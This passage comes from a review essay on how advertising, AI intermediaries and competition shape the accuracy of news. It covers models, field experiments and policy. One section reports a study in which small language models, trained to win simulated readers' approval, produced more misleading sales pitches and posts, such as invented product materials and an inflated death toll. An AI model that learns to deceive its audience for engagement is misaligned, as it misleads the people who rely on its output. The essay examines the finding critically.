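| Cost of a falsehood relative to a truthful report (θ) | False share of new content | Truthful output | False output |
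|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or more | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 59% | 72 | 102 |
| 0.2 | 86% | 50 | 307 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 31 | 1,100 |

When falsehoods become cheaper to produce, the amount of truthful reporting falls, as well as its share, because falsehoods take up the time of readers who can't tell them from the truth. Discerning readers are therefore worse off too, even though falsehoods don't fool them.

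Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet are confident that AI lowers θ, the cost of a falsehood relative to a truthful report, but less sure how it affects ω, the share of readers who recognise falsehoods. Outlets can use AI to disguise falsehoods and readers can use it to detect them, a contest the paper calls the "drone war effect". Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet presume that outlets are winning. If readers won instead and ω rose from 0.6 to 0.8, falsehoods would appear only once they cost less than a fifth as much as truthful reports. But when a falsehood costs 1 percent as much as a truthful report, more than 99 percent of readers would have to recognise it to keep falsehoods out of the market.

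The model leaves out reputation. What an outlet publishes today has no effect on its later profits, so its expected loss from misleading readers is zero in the honesty condition. This assumption fits a content farm but not an established newspaper. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet acknowledge that adding reputation might be an important extension.

### When an AI answer replaces the visit

AI can also damage reporting without a single falsehood. In the same model, readers spend a share λ of their reading time with intermediaries such as search engines and AI assistants, and only the remaining 1 − λ earns money for outlets. Outlets build on what society already knows, and that stock of knowledge, Q, goes out of date at a constant rate δ. When little is known, new reporting is difficult and expensive. When a great deal is known, there is less left that readers want to find out. Truthful reporting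 survives only if there is some stock of knowledge at which

new truthful information produced > δ × Q

Without such a stock, knowledge goes out of date faster than outlets replace it, until none is left. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call this an information collapse.

With the parameters used in the model's diagrams, the stock of knowledge can collapse abruptly. When intermediaries take 20 percent of reading time, the stock settles at about 6.2 in the model's units. At 40 percent it settles at 5.0 and at 50 percent at 3.5, but just above 50 percent it falls to zero. A temporary shock can also cause a collapse, since at 20 percent a stock pushed below about 1.5 would keep falling after the shock ended. None of these parameters comes from data, so the model can't show how close real markets are to collapse.

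When falsehoods are cheaper to produce, collapse begins at a smaller intermediary share of reading time. With ω at 0.6, that share is about 31 percent if θ is 0.3 and about 1 percent if θ is 0.2.

AI also spreads information more efficiently, so outlets can produce new reports more cheaply but gain less from having news first. Li (2025), in *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms"*, traces this reasoning to a 1980 paper by Sanford Grossman and Stiglitz on financial markets. If prices instantly revealed everything investors had learned, no investor would pay for research. AI may therefore give each person access to more of what society knows while society as a whole learns less. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet also point out that AI's mistakes currently protect publishers, because people who don't fully trust an answer still visit the source. More accurate assistants would weaken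 that protection.

Unlike the intermediaries in the previous model, the platform in Chan's *AI and the Collapse of the www* (2026) makes decisions. It controls how many visits its AI answers leave for publishers, who use the income from those visits to fund new content. A platform that gives too little weight to its future supply of content sends publishers too few visits, and costly reporting can become "subcritical", meaning that it dies out because each round produces less than the last. Suppose every 100 reported articles earn enough to pay for 105 more. If AI answers divert a fifth of that income, the 100 articles pay for only 84, and after ten rounds about 17 are left. Chan shows that this can happen even if all content is truthful, the AI's answers are accurate and readers are rational.

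Visits also show which sources people find useful. With fewer visits, conventional search has less of this information and gets worse, so more people turn to AI answers and publishers lose still more visits. Chan therefore argues that payments to publishers must make up for their lost income, and that someone must also replace the lost measurements of quality.

Competition among AI platforms could make them more short-sighted. Suppose sending a reader to a publisher costs a platform 1 cent, and the visit finances reporting that will be worth a total of 2 cents to AI platforms in later answers. A platform with the whole market would send the reader. If four equal platforms can all use the reporting, each would gain only half a cent from sending the reader, so none would do it. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet raise the same possibility but leave it for later research.

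An earlier model, in Sandrini and Somogyi's *Generative AI and deceptive news consumption* (2023), has one typical reader who divides time between news and deceptive articles, such as clickbait or fake news, and who can read news at an outlet or through an AI portal. Early improvements in AI shift the reader's time towards deceptive articles. This makes the reader worse off and gives outlets less reason to invest in news, which harms the reader further. Once AI passes a certain level, further improvements benefit readers, but still not news outlets.

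*AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets* (2025) models another problem for advertising, AI agents that visit websites for their users. If a fifth of a site's visits come from agents that will never buy anything, and advertisers can't tell which visits those are, an advertiser who used to pay 1 cent per visit will offer only 0.8 cents. The site then earns less from human visits too. In the model, the advertising-funded market collapses once people delegate enough of their reading to agents. A publisher does better by charging agents for access than by blocking them or doing nothing.

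### How many visits AI summaries take away

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured the loss of visits in a field experiment. AI Overviews are summaries that Google shows among its search results, often at the top. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a Chrome extension that recorded their searches for up to two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for one randomly chosen group. For another group, it removed the summaries and moved the other results up so that the page looked normal.

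Agarwal and Sen found that summaries came up in about 42 percent of searches. On those searches, the summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8 percent and increased searches that ended without any click by 34.5 percent. An earlier draft put the drop in clicks at 38 percent, from 0.61 per search without a summary to 0.38 with one. Averaged over all searches, that is about 10 fewer clicks per 100. On searches that didn't trigger a summary, users with and without access to summaries clicked equally often, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference.

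People didn't make up for the lost clicks by searching more. They didn't stay longer or engage more on the sites they still visited, and only about 8 percent of all clicks were on links inside the summaries. In a survey afterwards, those who had seen summaries didn't find searching easier or the results better. A third group, which the extension sent to Google's conversational AI Mode, clicked through to websites even less. But many people in that group dropped out or found ways around the extension, so the group's results are less reliable.

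The loss for a single outlet depends on where its readers come from. If 30 percent of its visits come from Google, and half of those come from searches that now show a summary, a 40 percent fall in clicks costs it 6 percent of its visits. That would hurt the outlet, but it is much smaller than the collapse in Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's diagrams. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) reports a smaller effect on Wikipedia than the experiment found across websites, and suggests that other kinds of publishers may lose more. Neither study followed publishers long enough to see whether they cut back on reporting.

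### Reliable publishers keep AI out

Publishers can ask AI companies not to use their pages by listing the companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, in a robots.txt file. Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, tracked this file and the visits to 8,082 news and media sites over four years. They used reliability ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates 54.5 percent of the sites high or very high for factual reporting. Among sites that blocked a given AI platform from searching or retrieving their pages, 85 to 97 percent had one of these ratings, depending on the platform.

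*Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons* (Zhu, 2026) found that among 9,611 publishers, about 47 percent of the most factual outlets restricted at least one AI crawler, compared with 8 percent of the least factual. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports that more than 80 percent of misinformation sites disallow no AI crawlers. A site that invents its stories has little original work to protect, and if it wants influence, it gains whenever an AI assistant repeats its claims.

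As reliable publishers blocked AI crawlers, the pool of sites open to ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, became less factual. Publishers that blocked Perplexity lost 46 to 48 percent of the visits it had been sending them, and most of those visits went to other large sites. Publishers seem aware of this trade-off. In Zhu's figures, the most factual outlets were 18 percentage points more likely to block crawlers that collect training data than crawlers for AI search, which can send readers to their sites.

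So far, AI platforms have sent readers to sources at least as reliable as those found through ordinary search. On a scale from 0 to 10, where lower scores mean more factual sources, the sites that five AI platforms sent readers to in 2025 averaged between 1.68 and 2.18, and those reached through ordinary search averaged 2.50. This is partly because AI platforms send far more of their readers to academic journals and institutions. Newspapers received 23.6 percent of the visits from ordinary search but only 6 to 13 percent of those from AI platforms. Readers of AI answers may therefore be well served today while the newspapers that report new facts receive less of the income.

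### Language models trained to win an audience

A language model can also learn to mislead when its developer trains it to be popular. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for products listed on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles, and were told to stay truthful.

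For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty readers with different personalities, who each commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most readers chose. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. This training resembles ranking by engagement, except that the reward directly changes the model that writes the text.

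El and Zou then had the trained and untrained models compete on new material. They used GPT-4o to compare each message with the facts it was supposed to describe. The table gives the results for text feedback. A trained model that was no more popular than the untrained one would win 50 percent of its contests.

| Setting | Model | Contests won after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
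|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one case, the untrained model's sales pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material, while the trained model's pitch said it was silicone, which the product listing didn't support. In another, a post about a bombing in Pakistan raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour. Across both training methods, the unwanted behaviour increased after training in 18 of 20 comparisons. The two exceptions were for Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate.

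El and Zou's best-known figure, a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation on social media, reflects a rise in Qwen's rate from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. Some of their other headline figures combine different experiments. For instance, they report a 6.3 percent gain in sales alongside a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from one training method and the rise from the other. The method that produced the larger gain in sales increased deception by 5.7 percent.

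Deception also can't explain most of the models' success. The share of Qwen's posts that were misleading rose by about 3 percentage points. Even if each of those extra posts went from an even chance of winning its contest to a certain win, they would account for only about 1.6 of the 7.5 points Qwen gained. The falsehoods look more like a by-product of learning a livelier style. A developer could perhaps remove them without losing much of the audience, although El and Zou didn't test that.

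The simulated readers limit what the experiment can show. They saw only the two messages, couldn't check them, and didn't meet the same writer again after being misled. In the honesty condition, both the detection probability and the future loss were zero, so the experiment measures the temptation to mislead without the penalty. El and Zou also had real people compare sales pitches by Llama, and these people chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases. The training did make the pitches more persuasive to people, but this test doesn't show how they would react to learning that a pitch was false.

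### When doubt helps a trusted outlet

Readers can also use AI, and an assistant that judges sources well would make it easier to be selective. In Chujyo and colleagues' model, cutting the cost of being selective from 10 to below 5 could restore quality in the market where it otherwise collapsed. Readers can also avoid checking everything by relying on an outlet they trust, and that trust may become more valuable as fakes improve.

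In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) use a simple model to explain how AI-generated fakes can benefit a trustworthy outlet. Readers want accurate information, so they read an outlet less when its reports contain more error. Fakes add the same amount of error to every outlet's reports, but a trustworthy outlet can filter some of it out. Suppose a careful newspaper's reports have an error variance of 1, a careless rival's have 2, and fakes would add 1 to each. If the newspaper lets through only 30 percent of the added error and the rival lets through all of it, their variances rise to 1.3 and 3. If readers divide their time in inverse proportion to error variance, the newspaper's share rises from 67 to 70 percent, even though its reports have become less accurate. With these numbers, the newspaper gains share as long as it lets through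 less than half of the added error.

To test this, the researchers worked with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large and respected German newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 of its readers took one of two short quizzes. One group tried to tell AI-generated photographs from real ones and got 28 percent of the answers right, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four options. The other group named the countries where real photographs were taken and got 88 percent right.

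The AI quiz made people more concerned about misinformation and slightly less trusting of every news source in the survey, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung. Yet they visited its pages 2.5 percent more often than the other group over the next three days. Five months later, about 1.1 percentage points more of them were still subscribers, meaning about a third fewer had cancelled. Campante and colleagues estimate this would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

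Allcott and Gentzkow expected fakes to weaken honest outlets by making readers sceptical of all news. The German experiment suggests that an outlet can lose some trust but have more income to protect, and so a stronger reason to be accurate. But 94 percent of the people who took the quizzes were already subscribers, and the increase in visits came from heavy readers, with no detectable change among light ones. The concern may also have been temporary, because the two groups were about equally worried in a follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026. A new outlet that reports just as carefully has no loyal readers, so the same doubt could make it harder for that outlet to find an audience.

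## Do experiments and market data support the models?

Experiments support the models' prediction that paying for attention makes content less informative, but they haven't shown that it makes writers publish more false statements. Market evidence is harder to interpret because a new rival usually takes both readers and advertising income from an outlet, and either loss could explain a fall in quality.

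### Paying writers to attract readers

Serra-Garcia (2025), in *The Attention–Information Tradeoff*, hired 149 freelance writers through the online marketplace Fiverr, typically for $20 each, to summarise research articles about cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate. The writers worked from each article's abstract and press release, so coders could compare every statement with its source.

The writers' tasks differed only in the goal and in how to earn a $5 bonus. Some writers were asked to inform people, and earned the bonus if a test reader could answer questions about the research. Others were asked to make people want to read more, and earned it if the test reader clicked for details. The rest were asked to write something people would share, and earned it if the test reader expected their summary to spread furthest. More than 3,200 Americans then read the 595 summaries and answered questions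 about the research. The figures in the last two rows of the table are the averages in the first row plus the estimated effects of the other two bonuses.

| Bonus for | Accurate statements per summary | Statements not in the materials | Readers who clicked for details | Correct answers from the summary alone | Correct answers, all readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | 4.3 | 0.8 | 20% | 57% | 62% |
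| Clicks | 3.7 | 1.5 | 25% | 52% | 59% |
| Sharing | 3.5 | 1.7 | 24% | 50% | 56% |

Writers who wanted clicks or shares replaced about one in six accurate statements with material of their own, often something that made the research seem relevant to the reader. Errors were rare, at fewer than 0.4 per summary, whatever the bonus.

Of the summaries written for clicks, 39 percent mentioned whom or what the researchers had studied, compared with 48 percent of those written to inform. The omissions misled some readers. People who read the click-seeking summaries were more likely to assume, wrongly, that a study's participants represented the American population. In a separate test with 501 people, readers of the click-seeking summaries were also more likely to think that doctors officially recommended what the research suggested, which was false in four of the five cases.

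Extra clicks made up for part of the loss, because people who read the details answered about 82 percent of the questions correctly. With these averages, about a third of readers, instead of a quarter, would have to click for the click-seeking summaries to leave people as well informed overall as the plain ones.

Chen and Suen's model also predicts that quality can fall without any lying. In the model, outlets put less into a story because readers give it little attention, whereas these writers left things out to make readers curious.

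The error count may understate the problem, because coders could class unsupported advice as added material instead of as an error. About 41 percent of summaries written for sharing drew a conclusion that the research didn't support, such as telling readers to change their diet because of a correlation, compared with 29 percent of summaries written to inform. The difference was only marginally significant.

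The freelancers also knew they were taking part in research, which may have made them more careful. But Serra-Garcia found few errors in real headlines about the same articles on news sites, blogs and Twitter. When GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, wrote 360 summaries, telling it to seek clicks or shares also reduced the accurate information in them. The effects were smaller than for the freelancers, and the model added almost no information of its own.

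### Paying by the click at a Kenyan news site

Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Engagement*, tested a similar incentive at a news site in Kenya, where freelance writers chose their own subjects and how much to publish. The site had paid 100 Kenyan shillings, about $0.96, for each article. In September 2017 it moved 74 randomly chosen writers to payment by views for five months, kept 72 on the old rate and let another 71 choose between the two. Under payment by views, an article earned nothing if it had fewer than 400 views, 100 shillings if it had 800 and about 150 if it had 5,000.

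| Outcome | Average under the old rate | Effect of paying by views |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per writer per day | 0.62 | −0.46 |
| Views per article | 1,320 | +3,925 |
| Views per writer per day | 724 | +771 |
| Minutes spent preparing an article | 31 | +8 |
| Share of articles about politics | 35% | +33 points |
| Share of articles about national stories | 38% | +19 points |
| Editors' quality rating (1 to 5) | 2.69 | −0.04 (not significant) |

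The site got about twice as many views from writers paid by views and paid them about half as much. Local news lost the most. A writer under the old rate published roughly 0.38 local stories a day, and one paid by views published about 0.07, based on combining the averages in the table.

Editors rated each article for accuracy, depth, impartiality and style without knowing which contract its writer had. The estimated effect on their ratings is precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 points. Writers seem to have used the extra minutes to increase engagement, since their headlines contained 17 percent fewer positive words and their articles became more negative. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, creators who compete for engagement increase both quality and tricks, but the Kenyan editors saw no gain in quality even though the writers worked harder on each article.

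The gap in political coverage may exaggerate how much the new contract changed writers' choices. Editors often rejected articles that duplicated existing ones, and writers on the old rate moved away from politics after the experiment began, perhaps because writers on the new contract had already covered the main stories. The experiment also overlapped with a disputed presidential election, which gave writers stories that were unusually good at attracting views.

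Balbuzanov and colleagues found that writers were poor at predicting how many views an article would get. Writers on the old pay rate were off by about 6,200 views on average, several times what a typical article received, and paying writers by views didn't improve their predictions. The models generally assume that outlets know what attracts attention. Real outlets may have to learn this by trial and error, so they could take longer to reach the outcomes the models predict.

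### Headlines that attract clicks

The largest experiments on what attracts clicks are the headline tests that news sites run on their readers. Robertson and colleagues analysed 22,743 of these tests from Upworthy in *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* (2023). The tests covered about 105,000 versions of stories, which readers saw more than 370 million times and clicked about 5.7 million times. Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and positive words lowered it.

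The effect on a single story is small. Every 10,000 views produced about 154 clicks, and one more negative word would have added three or four. Three more negative words would raise clicks by about 7 percent. If income rises in proportion, the temptation in the honesty condition is 0.07, compared with 0.5 to 2 in the earlier invented example. But a negative headline can be accurate, so this figure measures the appeal of negative wording, not the gain from misleading readers.

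Digital Content Next's *Do negative headlines drive news traffic* (2023) points out that the Upworthy data come from 2013 to 2015 and that readers' habits may have changed since. It also notes that words expressing fear slightly reduced clicks, so not every kind of negative wording attracts readers.

Berger (2024), in *How digital media markets amplify news sentiment*, planned an experiment with up to 400 professional journalists in Germany to test whether they respond to such preferences. One group would receive a flat payment, another would earn more when readers clicked on its headlines, and a third would earn more when readers signed up for a newsletter. The journalists would write their own headlines and also choose among positive, neutral and negative ones. Berger planned to show the results to about 1,600 readers.

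*How Digital Media Markets Amplify News Sentiment*, a summary by ZEW, the German economic research institute that hosted a seminar on the work, reports that journalists chose more emotional headlines when their pay depended on clicks or subscriptions. Readers spent longer on articles with sensational headlines but remembered fewer facts. An outlet that chose headlines by reading time would therefore have picked the ones from which readers learned less.

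The subscription result complicates the idea that subscribers restore an outlet's incentive to be accurate. That incentive depends on renewals, but the journalists in Berger's study were paid when someone signed up for a free newsletter after seeing a headline, so they had no reason to keep subscribers. A newspaper that pays staff for new subscriptions and ignores cancellations might get similar headlines.

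Berger also compared the online and printed editions of major newspapers and found the online headlines more emotional, and particularly more negative. Max Planck Society's *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy* describes a similar change in about 40 million headlines from English-language news outlets over two decades. These comparisons fit the experiments, but online headlines do more than attract attention. A printed headline sits above its article, whereas an online one often has to make sense alone in a feed.

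### Changing what a platform shows

Stewart and colleagues' Facebook data and Immorlica and colleagues' Twitter data fit their models, but the correlations were weak and neither test changed what a platform rewarded. Capozza and colleagues review studies in which other researchers changed the ranking itself.

In an experiment with 8 million social media users in India, Kalra (2025) replaced engagement-based ranking with randomly chosen posts. Platform use fell by 35 percent, and exposure to toxic content fell by 27 percent, mainly because people with a strong interest in such content used the platform less. Since exposure fell by less than use did, the share of toxic posts in what people saw probably did not fall.

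During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues gave some of 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users a feed in chronological order. The people with this feed spent less time on the platforms but saw more content from untrustworthy sources. Engagement-based ranking therefore doesn't always show people more of this content than a chronological feed does. One possible reason is that platforms also use signals other than engagement, and some predict how satisfied people will be with what they see.

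Neither experiment could show how outlets would respond if the ranking changed for everyone. Simonov and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this from the Russian news aggregator Yandex News. A day in its top five positions brought an outlet nearly 380,000 more visitors. After a law made aggregators less likely to feature independent outlets, those outlets published longer articles with longer titles, a style less suited to the algorithm. This supports the models' assumption that outlets adapt their work to the ranking, although an article's length is a poor guide to its accuracy.

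### New rivals and lost advertising

A newspaper may cut reporting because a rival has taken some of its readers or because it earns less from each reader. Suppose a court reporter costs $60,000 a year and keeps 2,000 readers who would otherwise leave, each worth $40 a year in advertising. The reporter then brings in $80,000 a year. If a rival also covers the courts and the reporter keeps only 1,200 readers, that revenue falls to $48,000. If there is no rival but advertisers pay only $25 per reader, it falls to $50,000. The newspaper drops the reporter in both cases, so researchers who observed only the cut couldn't tell which change caused it.

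Four studies that Capozza and colleagues describe help to separate the two.

| Change | New competitor for readers? | Less advertising income? | How newspapers responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television arrives in the United States | Yes | Yes | Less local news |
| French television starts to carry advertising | No | Yes | Less content that needs many journalists, and lower subscription prices |
| The classified-advertising site Craigslist spreads across the United States | No | Yes | Among those most dependent on classified advertisements, fewer newsroom staff and less coverage of local politics |
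| Broadband arrives in Norway | Yes | Yes | Lower costs, a smaller share of tabloid content and more serious news |

Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson (2024) studied the arrival of American television, which took both readers and advertising from newspapers. The cuts in local news that followed fit Chen and Suen's model but don't show that its mechanism caused them. Newspapers have also cut back on journalism after losing income without a new outlet dividing their readers' attention. This happened with Craigslist, which publishes no news, and with French television, which was already competing for people's time before it carried advertisements.

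These results fit models in which income from readers and advertisers pays for reporting, such as Galperti and Trevino's. They are harder to explain with Chen and Suen's model, where quality doesn't depend on what advertisers pay. Fragmented attention may still reduce quality, but the evidence from television can't show how much of the decline is due to fragmentation.

Bhuller and colleagues (2024) used differences in when broadband became available across Norway to study its effects on newspapers. Print readership and newspaper revenue fell sharply, and online readership rose by about as much as print readership fell. Yet local outlets supplied more serious news, which readers were less likely to find on other sites.

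The difference from the United States may be due to what the new rivals offered. The internet gave Norwegians plenty of free celebrity stories and other light reading, so a local paper had little to gain by adding more. Few other sites would have covered the local council. The Norwegian outlets seem to have set themselves apart by covering what others didn't, whereas the outlets in Jann and Schottmüller's model do so by being inaccurate. The Norwegian outlets were also cutting costs, so a larger share of serious news doesn't necessarily mean more reporting in total.

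Balbuzanov and colleagues point out that even a careful study of a market-wide change leaves some doubt about the mechanism. Studies of AI search summaries may eventually provide another test of the models, because the summaries take visits from publishers without adding reporters.

### Two senders in the laboratory

Samad and Rentschler (2023), in *Reducing Misinformation on Social Media*, tested whether competition improves accuracy in a game that 201 students played at Utah State University. A computer drew a red or a blue ball. One student, the sender, chose how likely a message about its colour was to be true, from 50 to 100 percent. Greater accuracy cost more:

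cost in dollars = 10 × (2 × accuracy − 1)²

An accuracy of 75 percent cost $2.50, 80 percent cost $3.60 and 100 percent cost $10. The receiver saw the message and its accuracy, but not the ball, and decided whether to endorse the message. The receiver earned $10 for endorsing a true message and lost $10 for endorsing a false one. The sender earned $10 if the receiver endorsed the message, true or not.

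A single sender has no reason to be more accurate than the receiver demands. Receivers endorsed 12 percent of messages with 50 percent accuracy, 44 percent of those with 60 percent accuracy and 90 percent of those with 70 percent accuracy, so a sender could stop at around 70 percent. With two senders, the receiver could endorse only one message, so each sender had a reason to be slightly more accurate than the other. Both paid for their accuracy, but at most one earned the $10 for an endorsement.

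Samad and Rentschler also tested a fact-checker that examined a quarter of messages at random and deleted the false ones, after which the sender had to choose again. In theory, this makes a sender less careful. If receivers insist on messages that are 70 percent likely to be true, a sender who knows that some falsehoods will be deleted can satisfy them with an accuracy of about 64 percent before checking.

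The table gives the average accuracy that senders chose. The last column uses Samad and Rentschler's formula to estimate how many of the messages that reached receivers were true.

| Version of the game | Accuracy chosen by senders | Messages reaching receivers that were true |
|---|---|---|
| One sender | 73.9% | 74% |
| One sender and a fact-checker | 75.5% | 80% |
| Two senders | 80.9% | 81% |
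| Two senders and a fact-checker | 78.9% | 83% |

Competition made senders more accurate, as the model predicted. The fact-checker didn't make a lone sender less careful. Samad and Rentschler conclude that fact-checking weakens senders' incentives when they compete, but the fall from 80.9 to 78.9 percent wasn't statistically significant. Receivers probably still saw slightly more true messages with the fact-checker, because it removed some false ones. Fact-checking also doesn't seem to have harmed receivers when there was only one sender, and it gave them almost as many true messages as competition did.

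Competition also made receivers more cautious. When the most accurate message available was 85 percent accurate, receivers endorsed it every time if there was one sender and 92 percent of the time if there were two.

The result for two senders may not hold for many. If ten senders competed for the same $10, each would win it one time in ten on average and could afford to spend only about $1 on accuracy. That would give an accuracy of about 66 percent, which is lower than a single sender chose in the experiment. The best of the ten messages would probably be much better than the average, so receivers who compared them all would lose less than those who saw one at random, but real readers rarely compare ten reports on the same subject.

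Senders in this game couldn't deceive receivers about their accuracy, because receivers saw the exact figure, unlike newspaper readers. Partners and roles also changed at random in each of the 20 rounds, so senders couldn't build a reputation. The experiment therefore supports models in which readers know how accurate each outlet is, such as Galperti and Trevino's. It can't show whether rivals would expose a hidden falsehood, which is how competition helps in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model.

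### Deception and lost trust

The field experiments and market studies mostly measure tone, subject or the amount of reporting. Deliberate deception is harder to study, partly because researchers can't responsibly pay people to spread dangerous falsehoods. Serra-Garcia chose research whose misreporting was unlikely to cause much harm, and asked readers which summaries they thought people would share instead of letting the summaries spread. These precautions protected the public, but they also meant that the experiment didn't cover the cases the honesty condition describes.

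A direct test of that condition would have to measure how much an outlet gains from a misleading story, how many readers find out, and how much income it loses when they do. Headline experiments measure clicks, which approximate the gain. Angelucci and Prat's surveys suggest how often people recognise false stories about major news. The lost income is the least studied of the three, because most experiments end soon after people read the article.

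In the Kenyan experiment, writers paid by the click got more views per article, but their advantage narrowed slightly over the five months. Their names appeared on their articles, so readers could have learned to avoid them. Interest in politics also faded after the election, and the data aren't enough to tell which mattered more.

Such losses could also fall on news outlets in general. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, roughly four in ten people said they often or sometimes avoided the news, and Capozza and colleagues note that these people were especially likely to complain that it was negative and repetitive. The survey can't show that engagement-seeking headlines caused the avoidance, but if they contribute to it, each outlet keeps the extra clicks while all outlets share the loss of readers. The honesty condition omits that shared loss, and Amini and colleagues' zero-sum contest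 excludes it.

Measuring a loss of trust takes many readers as well as time. Suppose half of an outlet's readers normally return within a year, and a misleading headline lowers that to 49 percent. By the usual statistical standards, a study would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment had less than a quarter of the participants this would require, and it tested a warning about fakes rather than misleading headlines. A newspaper is unlikely to run the direct test, because it would have to mislead half of its subscribers on purpose.

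## What would make accuracy more profitable?

Policy could change each term of the honesty condition: the gain from misleading readers, the chance of detection and the income from honest reporting that an outlet stands to lose. Readers rather than advertisers could pay for content, fact-checkers could expose more errors, and platforms could rank content by something other than engagement. Most of these measures have side effects, and in one model better fact-checking eventually makes outlets careless.

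### Who pays for the content

Advertising can make harmful content profitable even when users would be better off without it, as Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski show in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (2024). In their model, harmful content keeps people on a platform longer but makes their visit less worthwhile overall. An angry argument might do this if people can't stop reading it but wish they had never started.

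Suppose someone spends an hour a day on a platform and would pay up to 50 cents a day for it. With harmful content added, they would spend two hours a day there but pay at most 20 cents. If advertisers pay 10 cents for each hour, adding the content raises the platform's advertising income from 10 to 20 cents a day. A platform that charged a subscription would leave the content out, because adding it would lower the most it could charge from 50 cents to 20.

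This advantage of subscriptions can disappear when people value a platform more because others spend time on it. In an online appendix, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues show that a subscription platform may then display harmful content too, if it has many users and they aren't very sensitive to the price. In the example, if each user would pay 40 cents more for every extra hour the others spend there, the harmful content would raise the amount each would pay from 50 to 60 cents. A newspaper's readers probably gain less from one another, so the argument for subscriptions is stronger there. But that argument applies to misleading content only if readers notice that they are worse off.

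*What do news readers want?* (Martin, Pfiffer and Vasserman, 2026) studies what readers will pay for, using data from 2020 to 2023 from the website of a daily newspaper in a large American city. The site let non-subscribers read only two to four articles every 30 or 60 days before blocking them with an offer to subscribe. Readers couldn't see how many free articles they had left, and the newspaper changed the limits several times, so two people with similar reading habits could open the same article and only one would hit the paywall. By comparing how often such readers subscribed, the researchers estimated what different kinds of articles were worth to them.

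The articles that drew the most visits often weren't the ones that sold subscriptions. Syndicated advice columns attracted by far the most traffic, but readers were more likely to subscribe when the paywall blocked an article about public health, the economy or local politics. Readers valued the average article by a local news reporter about twice as highly as one by an entertainment writer. After subscribing, people read about twice as much, and columns and entertainment made up a larger share of their reading. An editor who looked only at subscribers' clicks would therefore undervalue the reporting that persuaded them to pay.

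Martin and colleagues also estimated that, with the same number of journalists, the newspaper would get the most visits by expanding entertainment and cutting local news, business and sports. It would get the most subscription revenue by expanding local news and cutting entertainment. Capozza and colleagues conclude that engagement data severely understate demand for investigative journalism. The evidence is firmer for serious news in general, since only about 1.3 percent of the newspaper's articles counted as investigative. The study examines which subjects readers pay for, so it can't show whether they would pay for greater accuracy on the same subject.

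Subscriptions make lost trust expensive. The newspaper's most common offer renewed at $14 a month, so it loses $168 when a subscriber who would have stayed another year cancels. If advertisers pay one cent a view, a misleading headline that draws 100,000 extra views earns $1,000, which is less than the newspaper would lose from six such cancellations.

But subscription outlets still recruit readers through social media and other platforms, where the same headline could bring in new subscribers. Whether that pays depends on how many stay. About half of the newspaper's new subscribers stayed at least a month past the introductory period, and a little over a quarter stayed six months past it. Martin and colleagues estimate that the newspaper would earn most by making the introductory period free, because renewals bring in most of the money. Relying on renewals should favour outlets that keep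 their readers' trust. However, Capozza and colleagues point out that automatic billing and awkward cancellation procedures also keep people subscribed, so readers may renew without being satisfied.

Subscriptions may not pay for the reporting either. Martin and colleagues estimate that an extra journalist on any subject would bring in less digital subscription revenue than their salary. A donor or government would have to contribute about $11,000 for the newspaper to produce one more investigative article a year without losing money. The cost rises to about $25,000 per article for the first 20 to 30 extra articles, and to more than $100,000 by the 55th, because good stories become harder to find. Such a subsidy would reduce what an outlet saves by skipping the reporting only if the outlet had to spend it on reporters. People who don't subscribe would still depend largely on free outlets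 that earn their money from clicks.

### Fact-checking and the effort to find facts

In the honesty condition, a higher detection probability always makes honesty more attractive. But *The Model of Clickbait* (Odora, 2025) shows that better fact-checking can backfire when readers can't tell a careless outlet from an unlucky one.

Suppose a reader thinks the town's tap water is equally likely to be safe or contaminated, and will buy bottled water only if they are at least 60 percent sure it is contaminated. An outlet decides how hard to investigate, and more effort makes its evidence more likely to be right. The outlet can write any headline, but the article must show its actual evidence, which the reader sees only after clicking.

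The outlet may be conscientious, meaning it wants the reader to decide correctly, or it may want only clicks. In the clickbait equilibrium, a click-seeking outlet always writes that the water is contaminated, because a reassuring headline gives the reader no reason to click, and the reader still clicks on the alarming headline because a conscientious outlet might have written it.

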